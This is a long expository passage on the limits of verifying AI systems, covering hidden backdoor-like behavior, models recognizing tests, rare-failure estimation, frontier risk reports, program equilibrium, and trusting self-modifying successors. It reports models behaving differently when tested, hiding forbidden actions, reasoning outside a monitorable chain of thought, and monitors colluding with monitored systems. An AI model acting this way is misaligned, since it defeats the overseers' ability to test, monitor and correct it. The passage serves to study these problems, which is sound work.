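The limit in the theorem comes from missing information. Agarwal calls this kind of limit an information barrier, as opposed to a computation barrier, and points out that unlimited computing power doesn't remove it.

A model's weights and the code that runs them determine how it responds to every input, so a checker that has both has all the information about the model. But the checker still has to work out what the weights and code imply, and exact verification can do that only for much smaller networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have hidden behavior that neither testing nor inspection can find efficiently.

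Inspection can still reveal things that outputs don't. A model that is careful only in tests has to process the signal that it is being tested, so its *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute, may differ from those of a model that is always careful. Santos-Grueiro shows that this difference can be enough to tell apart two models that act identically in tests, but doesn't claim that current tools can do so reliably. A model may also recognize a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, so signs of recognition alone don't show that it is dangerous.

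Researchers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by suppressing that recognition. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns in the activations of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were related to recognizing tests, and weakened them while the model ran. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This method gives better evidence than an ordinary test, but it depends on finding the right patterns and weakening them without disturbing anything else.

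### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Access to a model's internals can also help when failures are too rare to turn up in random tests. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, compared two families of methods for such cases.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in tests, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose a request consists of nine random digits, and the agent deletes a file only if all nine are 7s. This happens once in a billion requests. A tester can instead generate requests in which each digit has a one-half chance of being a 7, so that about one test in 512 leads to a deletion. Nine 7s are now 1,953,125 (5⁹) times as likely, so the tester divides the observed deletion rate by that number to get an estimate of about one in a billion. A few thousand tests are enough for a reasonable estimate.

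The tester has to know that 7s matter. Wu and Hilton got this kind of information from the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect a particular output's score. They used the gradients to favor inputs that made the rare output more likely.

*Activation extrapolation* can estimate how often a model fails without finding a single failure. A language model scores every possible next token, and in Wu and Hilton's experiments it always chose the one with the highest score. Suppose we run the model on a few thousand ordinary inputs and record how far the score of DELETE is below the highest score among the other tokens. If this gap follows a normal distribution and its average is six standard deviations above zero, the model will choose DELETE about once in a billion inputs. A more elaborate version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts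 from different inputs, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations.

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the probabilities of output tokens, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these probabilities using only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both families did better than ordinary random sampling.

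Both methods can miss a failure that occurs only when the model sees a secret password. Importance sampling fails if the search never gets close to a failing input, which is likely in this case. Extrapolation can fail because the model's ordinary activations may contain no sign of the password. The experiments also drew random inputs from simple, exactly defined distributions and measured only a single output token. Nobody has an exact definition of the conversations a deployed model will have, and a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens.

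A 2025 follow-up by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic uses realistic questions. For each one, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will give a certain harmful answer, even if it doesn't give that answer when asked. The highest probability in a set of questions tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger, so they can extend the trend to larger sets they haven't tested. They forecast several kinds of bad behavior for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had used. These forecasts still assume that the later questions resemble the earlier ones.

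The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile gone back to much smaller networks. It wants methods that estimate a network's average behavior from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge for such methods. Its researchers could explain some of the smallest but hadn't fully explained one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest number in a list.

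### The evidence about frontier models

Developers of the most capable models therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and direct assessments of the models. It argues separately that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

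METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

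The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it assesses the company's argument and adds no new tests of the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for thinking the risk is low also weakens as models become more capable. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect, whatever its dispositions. Once it can, its dispositions matter, and the evidence leaves those uncertain.

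A complete explanation of how a network works would address this uncertainty, and for years finding one was the main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of models. This proved difficult, while problems with current models became more pressing. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

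Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these incidents.

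Translating activations into ordinary language has proved more practical than explaining the whole network. Anthropic used a tool that does this to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found that the model sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools while people use its models, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. If a translation reveals a plan to delete the archive, investigators can look for further evidence of it. If it reveals no such plan, the model may still have one that the translation left out.

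## Can agents verify each other, or their own successors?

An AI agent may have to judge another agent before trading with it, sharing a task with it or handing its own job over to it. Discussions on the forum LessWrong commonly assumed that an agent with another agent's source code could work out how the other makes decisions. The opening post of the LessWrong thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* objected that Rice's theorem forbids this, even when the other agent is a copy of the first.

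Commenters replied that the theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. One mentioned programming languages such as Coq, in which every program that passes the compiler's checks is certain to halt. So an agent that wants others to trust it can make itself easy to read by submitting short, plain code with a proof attached.

### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with yours given first:

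| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

You earn 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once, both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by both cooperating.

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's text and then chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program then defects.

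A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself doesn't need to work out what the other program does, because identical programs given identical inputs behave identically. But if someone adds a comment to one program's source code, both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

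### Ending the simulation loop

A program could instead simulate the other one and copy its choice. If both do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever chooses. A reflective oracle would end the loop, but no program can replace one. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy that ordinary programs can use, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe and extend. With a 5 percent chance of cooperating outright, the program works as follows:

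1. With probability 5 percent, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and make the same choice.

When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it does the same, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate every time.

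A program that always defects can exploit the simulating program only 5 percent of the time. It earns 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If a program cooperates with probability q, the simulating program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. With these payoffs, the first program earns 1.1 + 0.9q on average, which is highest when q is 1.

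Simulation works even on a program nobody understands, such as a large neural network. But with three players, the process may never end, because each program has two others to simulate and each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that programs comparing texts can.

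### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that analyzes the other program instead of running it. FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

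Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □A means that A is provable.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
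2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, and by step 1 both are true. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2, because it follows from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between the two FairBots, even though that outcome may seem just as consistent with their rules. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's theorem on mutual inference, because each FairBot only has to establish one fact about the other, while Wolpert's devices must also be able to answer the opposite question.

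FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in arithmetic with an added axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom to prove that FairBot would defect, because FairBot defects only when its own search for a proof fails, and arithmetic can't prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency.

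| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always defects | Against one that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares texts | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| Simulates, with a 5% chance of cooperating outright | cooperates | cooperates | defects 95% of the time | cooperates |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
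| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because it may have to search infinitely many proofs. Critch studied a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. The original argument doesn't cover this version, because the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees might be longer than k.

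Critch closed this gap with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. By the theorem, the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For an efficient proof system, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit is k itself, which grows much faster, so two FairBots with a high enough limit cooperate.

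The result extends to pairs of different programs. It needs the following conditions:

- Each program cooperates whenever a short enough proof shows that the other will, and the proof system can establish this from the program's text.
- The system can write large numbers compactly and use abbreviations.
- Turning a proof into a statement about that proof doesn't make it too much longer.
- Each program allows longer proofs about longer opponents, and this allowance grows fast enough with the opponent's length.
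- Both programs' limits are above a certain threshold.

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question about two FairBots, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid reason. The theorem doesn't make the proof search practical, though. Even with an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters to consider.

### How fragile is proof-based cooperation?

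Differences in code affect FairBot much less than they affect the program that compares texts. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for the argument above. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two systems may even contradict each other on other matters.

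A small change to the rule can reverse the result, however. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs both defect, because each can prove that both will defect by the same argument with the two actions swapped. This happens even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, since it cooperates when it finds no proof.

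*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved, for a specific proof system, the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets this more generous program. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and the other looks for a proof that FairBot will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns a proof of one statement into an equally long proof of the other. So if both programs have the same limit on proof length, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the other program would defect even though FairBot had proved it would cooperate, which is impossible if the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects while the generous program cooperates and gets nothing.

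Some outcomes are still unknown. Suppose a program cooperates with FairBot only because its own search for a proof has failed. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove, within its limit, that the program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a short enough proof of this would settle an open question about how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction.

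Programs that achieve cooperation in different ways may also fail to recognize each other. For example, PrudentBot can't prove that Oesterheld's program defects against an unconditional defector, because Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 percent of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) therefore has PrudentBot prove only that the other program defects with high probability.

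All these results also assume that each player sees the program the other will actually run. Barasz and colleagues consider this perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of the setup. They don't conclude that intelligent agents will generally cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

### Language models as players

Language models can read and write such programs without searching for proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models released since then are much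 more capable, but a prediction of this kind still isn't a proof. This question was also easy to settle by running each program for ten rounds.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each game, each copy could see its opponent's program and rewrite its own. Some copies had instructions to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the copies told to deceive often wrote feints, code that seemed meant mainly to mislead the opponent, and they didn't earn much more than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

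Over successive games, the programs relied less on reading each other's code while running. The models mostly adapted between games, after seeing how the other side had played. Transparency helped the models adjust to each other in these experiments, but no program had a guarantee of what the other would do.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly improve one player's program in response to the other's. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative game on a grid. They use a language model to interpret programs approximately, partly because of Rice's theorem, although players who write their own programs could choose ones that are easy to verify.

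Duclaux and colleagues instead used language models for proofs. AI agents wrote most of the about 159,000 lines in the proof language Lean. The proofs establish how pairs of programs play against each other or, in the open cases, what the outcome depends on. In simulated populations made up of eight programs, every run ended in full cooperation when the programs could read each other's code. When they had only partial information about each other, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information.

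Cooperation isn't always desirable. If one AI system monitors another, the two could cooperate to hide problems from the people in charge. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other. They prove that program equilibrium produces no new equilibrium outcomes if, for any action, each player can switch to a program that takes it but looks the same to the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. This can happen when the players only test each other's programs.

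### The obstacle to trusting a successor

An agent that replaces itself with a better version also has to judge another program. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem *robust delegation*. The first agent decides what its successor will be like, but the successor may be much more intelligent than the first agent.

Suppose the archive agent follows one rule. It takes an action, such as installing a successor, only after proving in some system T that the action will never lead to a deletion. The successor will follow the same rule and use the same system. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor is supposed to come up with actions that the agent wouldn't think of. It could try to argue as follows:

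1. The successor acts only after T proves that the action will never lead to a deletion.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So none of the successor's actions will lead to a deletion.

T can't prove step 2. For each statement P, step 2 amounts to □P → P, and by Löb's theorem T proves this only if it already proves P. So the agent can't install a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the successor would never delete anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Adding step 2 as an axiom doesn't help, because a system whose axioms include its own soundness proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

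The obstacle arises when an agent has to trust its successor's reasoning. If the successor's code contains no way to delete anything, the agent can prove this from the code alone, whatever system the successor reasons in.

### A chain of weaker systems

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. For example, let PA be Peano arithmetic, and let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. An agent that uses PA+1 can trust a successor's proof in PA that an action never leads to a deletion. If the action did lead to one, PA could also prove that, by following events up to the deletion. PA would then contradict itself, which the added axiom rules out.

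An agent that uses PA+3 can therefore install a successor that uses PA+2, which can install one that uses PA+1, which can install one that uses PA. The last one can't use this argument to install a successor. Designers could start with PA+1,000,000 and allow a million replacements, but they would have to choose that number in advance. Each successor also has fewer axioms than its predecessor, even if it is faster and knows more about the world.

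Benja Fallenstein and others developed a repair called *parametric polymorphism*, which lets the agent and its successor use the same system. The system has a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Its extra principle is that if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ isn't 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1. An agent now acts only after proving that the action won't lead to a deletion within κ steps.

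Suppose the successor takes over after one step. It acts only on proofs that cover κ steps, and the first agent can trust those proofs for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step before the successor takes over gives κ steps, so the agent can install the successor. The successor can install its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

The principle is safe because it is trivially true when κ is 0, so everything the system proves holds when κ is 0. The principle is therefore also true when κ is 1, so everything the system proves holds when κ is 1, and the same reasoning covers every later number. People reasoning outside the system can conclude that no deletion will ever happen. The agents can't complete that argument within the system, so they have a guarantee only for κ steps. The method also doesn't suit requirements such as "answer every request eventually", because no fixed number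 of steps is enough to show a violation.

Other ways around the obstacle give up certainty. For example, a logical inductor learns to trust its own future probabilities, but only approximately and in the long run. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the problem only partly solved, especially for agents that have to reason with probabilities.

### Guarantees for systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can certify in advance that a system will stay safe as it changes itself. The argument uses a fixed procedure that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. It assumes the following about this procedure and the property in question:

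- If two programs behave alike, so do their next versions.
- The silent program lacks the property, and so does its next version.
- At least one program has the property but its next version lacks it.

Under these assumptions, no method can determine for every program whether the program and its next version agree, meaning that both have the property or both lack it. This follows from Rice's theorem, because the first assumption makes such agreement a behavioral property and the other two make it non-trivial.

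The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether a program's next version will have the property, even if we know that the current version does. The paper's own example is a counterexample. The property there is to answer every request, and each next version answers only request 0 and runs forever on the rest. Every program that has the property therefore loses it at the next step, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always correct. In this example, no algorithm can determine whether a program has the property in the first place.

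Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a system's safety can be certified to last only once its behavior has stopped changing. But if the archive agent retrains itself every night and sends its choices through a fixed gate that accepts only KEEP and COPY, it never deletes anything, even if its behavior never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting how a system may change can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. For a rule about a single action, that loss may be small.

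The first assumption is also unrealistic for a system that edits its own code. Two archive agents may behave alike even if one contains a DELETE line that it never reaches. If both remove the same test from their code, that line may become reachable, while the other agent stays harmless. The theorem as stated doesn't cover such edits, although predicting their effects may still be undecidable.

A different design makes the third assumption false. A small program outside the agent, an *installer*, could accept a new version only if it comes with a valid proof that it will never delete anything. Otherwise, the installer keeps the old version. If the proof system is sound, the installer never replaces a harmless version with one that deletes something.

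This design also avoids the Löbian obstacle. If each version contained its own installer, a proof that it never leads to a deletion would have to cover every version it might install, and so would depend on trust in the proof system. Because the installer is fixed and separate from the versions, each proof covers only one version's own actions. People who trust the proof system can then conclude that no version will delete anything, without any version having to prove that the system is sound.

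Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision leads to an endless regress like Yampolskiy's, because only another general, self-modifying AI could supervise such an AI. The installer is a counterexample, since it supervises every new version even though it only checks proofs and never changes. But someone has to supply those proofs, and nobody can yet do that for a large neural network, so the installer would have to reject the network or the designers would have to put it behind a gate.
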